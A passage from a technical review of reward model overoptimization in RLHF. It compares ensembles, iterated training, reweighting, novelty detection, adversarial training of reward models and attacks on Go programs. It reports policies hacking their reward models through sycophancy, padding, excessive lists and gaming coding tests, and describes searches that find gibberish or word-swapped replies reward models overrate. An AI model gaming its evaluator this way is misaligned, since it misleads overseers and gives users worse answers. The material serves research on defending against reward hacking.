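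Disagreement also increased as a policy moved away from its starting point, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The off-distribution view predicts this. Models that shared pretraining agreed more and tended to overrate the same replies.

Ensembles worked better when their members had less in common. In a summarization task with best-of-$n$ sampling, summaries chosen using a single reward model of the largest size beat the initial policy's 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, separately pretrained ensembles also led to overoptimization least often according to that judge, but a language model that had not trained on the same comparisons as the reward models detected more overoptimization.

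Even the more diverse ensembles did not stop five exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues looked for. Policies trained to be helpful wrote too many lists. Policies trained to summarize wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied more from the source. Policies rewarded for factual consistency wrote very short summaries and left out numbers. The ensemble members made the same errors, so their agreement did not show that the score was right.

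Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. Off-distribution failure can therefore explain the exploits that survive ensembling, but disagreement among the members can't be expected to reveal them.

Newer work mostly tries to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that attach several scoring layers to one shared network, average the weights of several reward models, or send each reply to specialized parts of a network. In one comparison it cites, giving each member its own small set of adjustments throughout the shared network (LoRA) worked better than giving each member only its own scoring layer. This fits the earlier finding that independence between members matters. It also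 suggests that sharing a pretrained network limits an ensemble, because the members will probably share many of that network's errors.

### Predicting the gain from repeated rounds

In iterated RLHF, developers collect judgements of the current policy's replies, retrain the reward model, and resume training. Gao and colleagues estimated how much this should help. Their law for reinforcement learning gives the gold score after a distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, as $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Suppose training covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. Every round then contributes

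$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right),$$

and the total is

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

The gain over a single round is $\beta d \log k$. The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.

For a fixed total distance, the formula predicts diminishing returns. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$ to the gold score, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. But if each round of new judgements continues to its own peak, the total distance and the total gold score both grow in proportion to the number of rounds, $k$. Four rounds should then achieve four times the gain of one, though this growth can't continue indefinitely because the quality of replies has a limit.

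### What repeated rounds achieve

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between them. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and fell below its starting value. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most methods gained little after the third round, and none eliminated overoptimization.

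Training on the comparisons from all rounds together worked best. But the fourth reward model had four times as much data as the first, so its improvement could have come from the extra data rather than from covering the policy's new replies. Another version of the experiment used only the latest 1,000 comparisons in each round, and it also improved greatly on the first round. Since the amount of data was the same, the source of the replies must have made the difference.

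This favors the off-distribution view, but the adversarial view also predicts that training on the new comparisons should help, because they include exploits the policy has already discovered.

The measured results don't test the formula cleanly. The formula describes a policy that continues from where the previous round ended. When Wolf and colleagues trained policies this way, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policies had overoptimized early and their replies had lost much of their variety, which left later rounds little to improve. The formula avoids this problem by assuming short rounds, but the experiment used long ones with a very weak KL penalty. Restarting from the initial policy in every round was the most reliable method, but the distances from separate rounds then don't accumulate.

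Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from successive rounds into ensembles. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging their scores was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, taking the mean or minimum score worked nearly as well as pooling all the comparisons. The members of these ensembles had trained on replies from different policies, a source of diversity that Coste and colleagues' ensembles lacked.

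### Reweighting the old comparisons

New judgements are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct the reward model without any. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling, retrains the reward model on the original comparisons but gives more weight to replies that the current policy is more likely to write. For a prompt $x$ with replies $y_1$ and $y_2$, the weight is

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_2 \mid x)},$$

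where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_1$ is the initial one. With enough data, this finds the reward model that is best for the current policy's replies, even if no setting of its weights is right everywhere.

The method can't supply evidence that the comparisons lack. In the length example, if nearly all the weight falls on answers close to 200 words, the slope of the fitted line drops from 0.69 to about 0.5. That slope is more accurate for those answers, but the line still rises, so a policy would keep lengthening its answers past the best length of 400 words. In theory a language model gives every possible reply some probability, so an unlimited dataset would contain the longer answers too, but they may be missing from a real dataset.

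The method improved results in all the settings that Ackermann and colleagues report. In their main summarization experiment, policies trained with ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time according to a gold reward model, and three stages of the new method raised this to 73.6%. But most of the improvement may have a different cause. The method also changes the KL penalty, so that each stage measures divergence from the policy at the end of the previous stage. In a separate test with one random seed, the researchers added the parts of the method one at a time:

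| Method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The moving reference alone produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. It left the reward model unchanged and allowed the policy to move farther from the data, so it should have made exploitation worse if exploitation is an off-distribution failure. The most likely explanation is that the original penalty had stopped the policy too early. Weakening that penalty also helped ordinary PPO, though less than the full method did.

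The weights were also very mild. Raw weights vary so widely that a few comparisons could dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair of replies that had become $e^{100}$ times more probable would then count only about 1.1 times as much as before. Correcting for distribution shift may still have helped, but these experiments are weak evidence that it was the main cause of the improvement. A small artificial task with two-dimensional actions, where the researchers used the raw weights, is better evidence. Three stages came close to the best possible policy on that task, while ordinary PPO stalled.

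### Detecting unfamiliar replies

Before the reward model scores replies, a detector could reject those that are unlike the training data. Recognizing such replies should be easier than scoring them correctly. A person can tell that a page of gibberish is unlike any normal answer without judging how good it is, and a network may be able to learn the same distinction. A policy could still learn to produce replies that fool the detector, and a strict detector would also reject good ideas that are new.

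Laidlaw and colleagues used a detector of this kind for tasks with many steps. They trained a second network to distinguish the current policy's behavior from the base policy's, and reduced the reward by a penalty based on that network's output. They kept retraining the network as the policy changed, which needed new samples of behavior but no human judgements. The policy was therefore training against the detector, which still worked well enough to prevent reward hacking in several environments, including the diabetes simulator.

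There is a theoretical reason to expect less success with exploits close to ordinary replies. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts ordinary images and labels them correctly. Suppose also that if someone changes an ordinary image by a distance of at most $\epsilon$, the system either rejects the result or still labels it correctly. The following procedure then labels images correctly without rejecting any, provided that nobody has changed them by more than $\epsilon/2$:

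1. Take the changed image and search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an image that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original image is in this region.
2. Return the label of whichever accepted image the search finds. That image is within $\epsilon/2$ of the changed one, so it is within $\epsilon$ of the original. Since the detector accepted it, its label must be correct.

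The search would take far too long to run in practice, so a usable detector might exist even if no usable robust classifier does. But the procedure needs no additional training data, so it is a good check on claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published defenses. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known one, which suggests the claims were too optimistic.

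The argument applies to reward models with the further condition that the changes don't alter a reply's true reward. Choosing between equally good phrasings meets this condition. A detector that caught every overrated variant produced by such changes to an ordinary reply would contain enough information to score all those variants correctly. Developers who can't build a reward model that withstands these changes should therefore doubt that they have built a detector that does.

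The theorem assumes a detector that withstands every possible change, but a policy in training tries only some of them, so a weaker detector might be good enough. The theorem also doesn't apply to replies that are far from every ordinary one, such as gibberish or extreme padding, and novelty detection is most promising for these. Detection is therefore a reasonable remedy for extremal exploits but a doubtful one for adversarial exploits close to the data.

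### Exploits that need little shift

Uncertainty estimates test the extremal description better than new judgements do, because they should help mainly when a reward model is extrapolating. The growing disagreement that Eisenstein and colleagues measured is good evidence that reward models do extrapolate during RLHF. The success of conservative ensembles with best-of-$n$ sampling also supports this, as do Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, in which penalties on divergence prevented a large loss of true reward.

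The overuse of lists is harder to explain as extrapolation. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies contained lists. The initial policy had learned to imitate the preferred replies, so it probably wrote lists about as often. After training, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members. If nothing else about the replies had changed, this increase would require a KL divergence of only about 0.6 nats, less than best-of-4 sampling produces.

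A single reply with a list was not unusual, even though the trained policy's overall mix of replies was, so a novelty detector would be unlikely to flag it and even the chi-squared penalty would barely discourage it. The comparisons contained many such replies and showed no overall preference for them, yet several reward models apparently scored them higher. To remove an exploit like this, developers have to correct the reward model's scores for fairly ordinary replies.

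## How well adversarial training and related defences work

If exploits are adversarial examples, training a reward model on adversarial inputs found by search should make it harder for a policy to exploit. The model should also have the same limits as other adversarially trained networks, such as failing against attacks left out of its training. Amodei and colleagues suggested this kind of training in 2016 but did not try it. The main tests on reward models date from 2025 and 2026.

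### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the comparisons as they stand. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst version of each comparison, which makes it a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r)}\Big[\max_{y' \in N(y_r)} -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y')\big)\Big].$$

Here $N(y_r)$ is the set of allowed changes to the rejected reply, none of which should make it better. The inner maximization looks for the changed reply that the reward model overrates most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the chosen reply wins anyway. In practice, developers alternate between the two:

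1. Hold the reward model fixed and search for replies that it overrates.
2. Add comparisons in which those replies lose.
3. Train the reward model on the old and new comparisons together.
4. Search again, because the new weights have different errors.

Adversarial training can work quickly when an exploit combines many small errors, as in the earlier example with 200 pairs of phrasings, because training on the exploit corrects them all at once. But the result depends on the inner search. Text has far too many possible edits to find the true maximum, and the training gives no protection against changes outside $N(y_r)$. Developers also need a way to tell that a reply is bad without paying people to read it.

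### Where the training examples come from

Adv-RM, a method that Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced, uses a second reward model to judge what the search finds. An attacking policy learns by reinforcement learning to write replies that maximize

$$r_1(x, y) - \lambda\, r_2(x, y),$$

where $r_1$ is the target's score and $r_2$ the second model's, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reply must also score higher on the target than the initial policy's replies to that prompt do on average. The researchers keep the replies for which the difference is unusually large, pair about 1,000 of them with good ordinary replies, and retrain the reward model from scratch.

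This definition of a failure draws on both descriptions. The attacker searches for high scores, as in the adversarial view, and Bukharin and colleagues treat disagreement between reward models as a sign that a reply is off-distribution. But they set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. At $\lambda = 10$, a reply that scores 1 on the target and −1 on the second model gives the attacker a reward of 11, while one that scores 3 and 1 gives −7, although the two models disagree by 2 points in both cases. The attacker therefore looks mainly for replies that the second model scores very low, whether or not they are off-distribution.

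REFORM, from Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, gets bad replies from a policy trained on reversed preferences. At each step it takes the $k$ tokens that this policy finds most probable and picks the one with the highest value of

$$r_\theta(x, \text{text so far plus the token}) + \alpha \log \pi_-(\text{token}),$$

where $\pi_-$ is the reversed policy. The first term steers the text toward a high score and the second keeps it fluent. The method also does the opposite, steering a good policy toward replies that the reward model underrates. Pathmanathan and Huang apply it to only 5% of the training comparisons, those with the lowest loss, and keep a new reply only if it reverses the reward model's ranking.

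Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid judging quality at all. They study reward models alongside the models that rank search results, and require only that an edited text $y'$ should not outscore its original $y$. Training adds a penalty proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\; r_\theta(x, y') - r_\theta(x, y)\big)^2.$$

The edits are random changes to characters and words, token swaps chosen with the reward model's gradients, and insertions of an unrelated sentence. Each training example gets one edit. A fourth method, projected gradient descent (PGD), alters the numbers that represent the tokens. It starts from a random point close to the original, takes one step in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on both the original and the altered version. PGD is the closest of the four to the min-max formula. The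 researchers also combined all four methods.

These methods differ in how far their examples are from ordinary text. Tamber and colleagues' examples are one edit away from a real reply, REFORM's are replies that a bad but fluent policy could have written, and Adv-RM's can be almost any text.

### Resistance to a new search

Before any hardening, the Adv-RM attack usually succeeded. Bukharin and colleagues first tested it on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model as the judge, and it succeeded on all 128 unseen prompts. An attack counted as a success only if the reply scored above average on the target and about two standard deviations below average on the gold model. They then attacked three leading public reward models and asked people to compare the replies with ordinary ones. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork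 model, 83% against a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% against a 340-billion-parameter one.

One reward model gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, another to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and the third to replies without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other. This pattern looks more like bugs in individual models than brittle features common to many. However, the search rewards the attacker for replies that a second reward model scores low, so it selects against exploits that transfer.

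After two rounds of retraining, a new run of the attack no longer succeeded. This is a better test than replaying the old examples, but the attack still had no way to find replies that fool both reward models.

The evidence for REFORM is weaker. Pathmanathan and Huang tested it on four kinds of prepared edits: padding, capitalized harmful words, repeated harmful phrases and misspellings. On average, the hardened models lost less accuracy than the originals, though they did slightly worse on capitalization. The researchers did not run a new search against the hardened models. Simpler methods that ignored the reward model found exploits, meaning bad replies that the model overrates, about as well as REFORM's search did.

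Tamber and colleagues attacked a 3-billion-parameter reward model much harder. For each of 300 rejected replies, their search tried 256 variants per step for up to 512 steps. An attack succeeded if the edited reply outscored the chosen one. For inserted sentences, it succeeded if a good reply's score increased at all. The average number of steps is in brackets.

| Attack | Ordinary reward model | Trained on gradient-guided swaps | Trained with all four methods |
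|---|---|---|---|
| Random character and word edits | 93.3% (98) | 73.7% (226) | 62.7% (276) |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95.3% (94) | 68.3% (258) | 64.7% (272) |
| Plausible word swaps | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (76) | 97.0% (83) |
| Inserted unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.03% |

Hardening the reward model made every attack more difficult, but the attack that swaps in words that are plausible in context according to a language model still succeeded 97% of the time. This attack matters most for policy training because it produces the most readable text, and the exploits that policies find are also fluent. The 97% figure may overstate the reward model's errors, because dozens of swaps may have improved a rejected reply. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible swap can deserve a slightly higher score.

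### Whether policies exploit the hardened models less

Making a reward model resist attacks is useful for RLHF only if policies then exploit it less. Checking whether they do is also the best available test of the adversarial description, because if policies exploit the same weaknesses that directed searches find, removing those weaknesses should delay overoptimization.

Adversarial training helped in the experiments by Bukharin and colleagues. When a gold model scored the policies, those trained on the adversarially trained reward model reached a slightly higher peak and then showed little of the usual decline. With reward models trained on human comparisons, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. Two kinds of ensemble did worse than adversarial training.

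Training on gibberish and missing punctuation helped the reward model resist a policy that wrote neither, which is puzzling. Ordinary policies hardly ever produced the failures that the attack found. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against the unhardened reward model for three times the best number of steps, its replies met their strict criterion for an attack on only 1.3% of unseen prompts. Many of its replies were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting.

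One explanation is that the searched replies and the policy's quirks exploit some of the same features, as the adversarial view would predict. Another, from the off-distribution view, is that any batch of strange, poor replies helps by training the reward model on more of the space. The comparison method RRM helps to separate these explanations because it adds replies taken from other prompts, without a search. RRM performed strongly, but training with Adv-RM was more stable and needed only about 1,000 new comparisons, whereas RRM expanded the dataset to between two and five times its size. The search therefore seems to have helped in a way that variety alone did not.

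Tamber and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They trained Llama 3.1 8B policies against ordinary and hardened reward models, and had the language model Gemini 3 Flash compare the policies' responses to 1,774 prompts. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, the policy from the moderately hardened reward model won 46.1% of comparisons and lost 39.9%. With a coefficient of 0.01, it won 46.3% and lost 42.6%. Both differences were statistically significant.

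The policies trained on hardened reward models also stayed closer to the initial policy, but this can't be the whole reason for their advantage. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.02 should also have kept the policy trained on the ordinary reward model closer, yet it lowered that policy's win rate over the initial one from 55.5% to 52.5%. A stronger penalty would be expected to help an overoptimized policy, so this drop suggests that the policy had not yet reached that point. The experiment is therefore better evidence on whether hardening improves the reward signal under moderate pressure than on whether it prevents a collapse. Still, most of the training edits were tiny changes to real replies, and on the off-distribution view there is little reason to expect those to help.

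REFORM's experiments can't resolve the question because they involved little optimization against either the original or the hardened reward model. Best-of-16 sampling produces a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats, and Pathmanathan and Huang stopped PPO early. Under best-of-16, PPO and DPO, policies using the hardened reward model produced replies that were as harmless as those produced with the original, or slightly more harmless.

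Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), who are outside these teams, compared defences against more familiar exploits. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, they trained Llama 3.1 8B policies with PPO against three reward models: an ordinary one, one hardened with Adv-RM, and one retrained on exploits that their own attacking policy had found.

| Behavior | Initial policy | Ordinary reward model | Adv-RM | Retrained on their attacker's exploits |
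|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, such as giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 |
| Gaming the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% |

Adv-RM prevented about 60% of the rise in sycophancy, 72% of the growth in length and 39% of the rise in test gaming, but the resulting policy still gamed the tests more than a third of the time. Averaging an ensemble of reward models, without searching for adversarial examples, prevented 53%, 61% and 31% of the same increases, so the search added only a little. Beigi and colleagues, who ran the comparison, were promoting a rival method that beat all of these, and they may not have tuned the others as carefully.

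They attribute Adv-RM's remaining failures to biases that both of its reward models learned from the same data, a limitation Bukharin and colleagues also name. If both models score flattery highly, the attacker gains nothing by flattering, so the new training data won't contain any flattery. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles failed on such exploits because their reward models also shared biases.

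### Weighting uncertain scores and editing the final layer

Two further defenses do not use searched inputs. The first changes how training uses the reward model's scores. In algorithms like GRPO, the policy generates a group of replies to each prompt, and a reply's advantage $A_j$ is its score minus the group's average. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that advantages with the wrong sign cause much of the damage, because they make training reinforce bad replies.

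The final layer of a typical reward model computes the score as $w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is a list of internal features of the reply. If the weights $w$ change by $u$, the advantage changes by $u^\top(h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average. This is at most the length of $u$ times the length of $h_j - \bar h$, so the smallest change that can reverse the sign has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

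The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each reply's contribution to training by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two replies both score 0.5 above average, but the first has features at distance 1 from the average and the second at distance 5. Their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training reinforces the first reply less strongly and discourages the second.

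The adversary here changes the reward model's weights, not the reply. The method is similar to an ensemble because it in effect checks whether many slightly different reward models agree on the sign. But replies that are fragile to weight changes also tend to be fragile to input changes. Replies with a larger $\Delta_j$ also tended to keep their sign when Ono and colleagues added noise to the input, with a rank correlation of 0.67.

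On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, ordinary training raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 15.7% to 21.0%, and SignCert-PO raised it to 60.0%. On general instructions with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, ordinary training lowered the win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while SignCert-PO raised it to 48.6%. SignCert-PO did not improve on ordinary training when the same Qwen policy was used for summarization, scoring 66.0% compared with 66.9%, and another method reached 78.3%. All these figures come from gold models, which the researchers also used to choose each method's settings.

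For the Pythia policy, SignCert-PO ended with a higher gold score than ordinary training reached at its peak, so stopping ordinary training early could not have matched it. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, and with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. Ono and colleagues note that the method addresses only errors of sign, though errors of size can also matter.

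HARVE, the second defense, edits the reward model directly. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) first introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. For the professional part, which covers law, policy and compliance, a language model rewrote good answers to add a single flaw while keeping their length and structure. Eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of cases on average. But one 3-billion-parameter model did so only 21.4% of the time when the flawed answer lacked necessary caveats. This model made large errors close to ordinary text, even though nobody had searched for inputs that would fool it.

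To correct such errors, HARVE takes the pairs that fool the reward model and averages the difference between the features of the flawed and the good answer. This gives one direction for each kind of flaw. It then removes the part of the weights that lies along those directions:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w,$$

where $P$ projects onto the space that the directions span. Suppose there is one direction, the weights have a component of 0.5 along it, and the flawed answer lies 2 units farther along it than the good one. The flaw then earns 1 point. With $\alpha = 1$ it earns nothing, and with $\alpha = 1.5$ it costs half a point.

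The edit raised the average preference for good answers on the targeted kinds of flaw from 62.3% to 86.2%, while fine-tuning on examples of the same flaws reached only 69.6%. (These averages come from the paper's table of results; its text gives a smaller gain of 21.1 points.) A few directions estimated from a small number of examples were enough to correct many new cases, which is encouraging for plans that rely on repeated correction. But accuracy on other flaws fell slightly for three of the eight models, and the study did not train a policy against the edited models. Such training could still find errors along the remaining directions.

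### Accuracy, unforeseen attacks and scale

Stutz and colleagues found that hardening image classifiers often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs or requires more data. Reward models have lost little or no accuracy. Adv-RM scored 84.0% on the public benchmark RewardBench, against 83.3% for ordinary training. REFORM lost 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on another, which is 3 and 9 comparisons out of 512. The combined training by Tamber and colleagues lowered average accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9%.

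If a reward model's weakness came mainly from brittle features that do predict preferences, such as citations, removing them should noticeably lower its accuracy on ordinary comparisons. The small losses therefore mean that the training either removed mostly bugs or removed little. Adv-RM produced worse policies when it used more than about 1,000 examples found by search, probably because the examples were too alike. The search also needs computing power, and two rounds of Adv-RM took Bukharin and colleagues 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

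Training a model to resist one kind of attack often fails to protect it against another. In the experiments on search models and reward models, stronger training against swaps and PGD gave no reliable protection against inserted sentences. Protection carried over better in the other direction for reward models, where training on inserted sentences also lowered the success rate of random edits from 93.3% to 85.0%. Weak tests can hide these gaps. A hardened search model looked much safer than it was when Tamber and colleagues limited the attack's search to fewer variants and fewer steps.

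Making reward models larger has had mixed effects on their robustness. Tamber and colleagues tested three Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and inserted sentences fooled the larger models more often. On the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built for HARVE, a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model scored 79.9% and a 1.8-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 70.0%, but a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 82.8%. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand more optimization by ordinary policies. These results are compatible if larger models make fewer errors, so that a policy takes longer to find them, but still make enough for a thorough search to find.

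### Defended Go programs

The longest-running tests of hardened systems against new attackers used the board game Go. Researchers first trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The adversary played poorly by normal standards, but it got KataGo to form a ring of stones that the program failed to protect. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) later tested three defenses against this "cyclic" attack.

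KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to the program's training games, and the defended program never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computing power as the defense, and it then won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. Another adversary won 91% of games with a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

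They then ran nine rounds in which an adversary and the program took turns to train against each other. The program learned to beat every earlier adversary, but the last one still won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, and training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. All these adversaries used versions of the cyclic attack that human players find equally easy to stop. The researchers also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and cyclic attacks beat that too.

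A Go program should be relatively easy to defend because it plays far better than any human, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and every game has a clear winner. A reward model has none of these advantages, since its labels come from judges who make mistakes and the replies it scores can be any text.

RLHF is very similar to this contest in one respect, because the policy also trains against a fixed opponent, the reward model. The policy also has plenty of computing power. In Bukharin and colleagues' ordinary set-up, training the reward model took about 32 GPU-hours and training the policy took about 192, not counting the pretraining of either model. The Go adversaries needed only a small fraction of their opponent's computation.

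But the Go adversary could win only by exploiting its opponent, whereas a policy can also raise its score by writing better replies. As long as real improvements remain, a reward model therefore only has to make exploits harder to find than those improvements. The policy also starts out writing fluent text, usually has a KL penalty that keeps it close to that starting point, and gets few attempts. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, it wrote four replies to each prompt per training step, while the attack could try up to 131,072 versions of a single reply. For these reasons, poor protection against strange inputs matters in RLHF only where a policy might come to write such inputs.

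The failure to generalize from one version of an attack to the next applies more directly to reward models, because a policy in training tries small variations on a successful exploit. A developer might retrain the reward model to reject one kind of flattery and then see the policy learn another. Adv-RM's attack stopped working after two rounds, an apparently better result than in Go, but this may not mean that the reward model had become safer. Three of the nine Go adversaries also did poorly against the program they had trained on. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those adversaries had got stuck and that the program was no safer, since the final adversary could beat every version of it.
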